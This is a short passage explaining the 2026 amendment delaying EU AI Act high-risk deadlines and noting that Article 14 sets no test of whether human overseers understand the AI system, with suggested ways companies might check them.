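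These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the requirements for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. The amendment didn't change the human oversight duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time.

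Article 14 doesn't prescribe a test of whether overseers understand the system, or a pass mark. Technical standards written to accompany the Act could add detail. In the meantime, a company could plant errors to check whether its overseers notice anomalies. It could also ask them about new kinds of cases to check whether they know the system's limitations.
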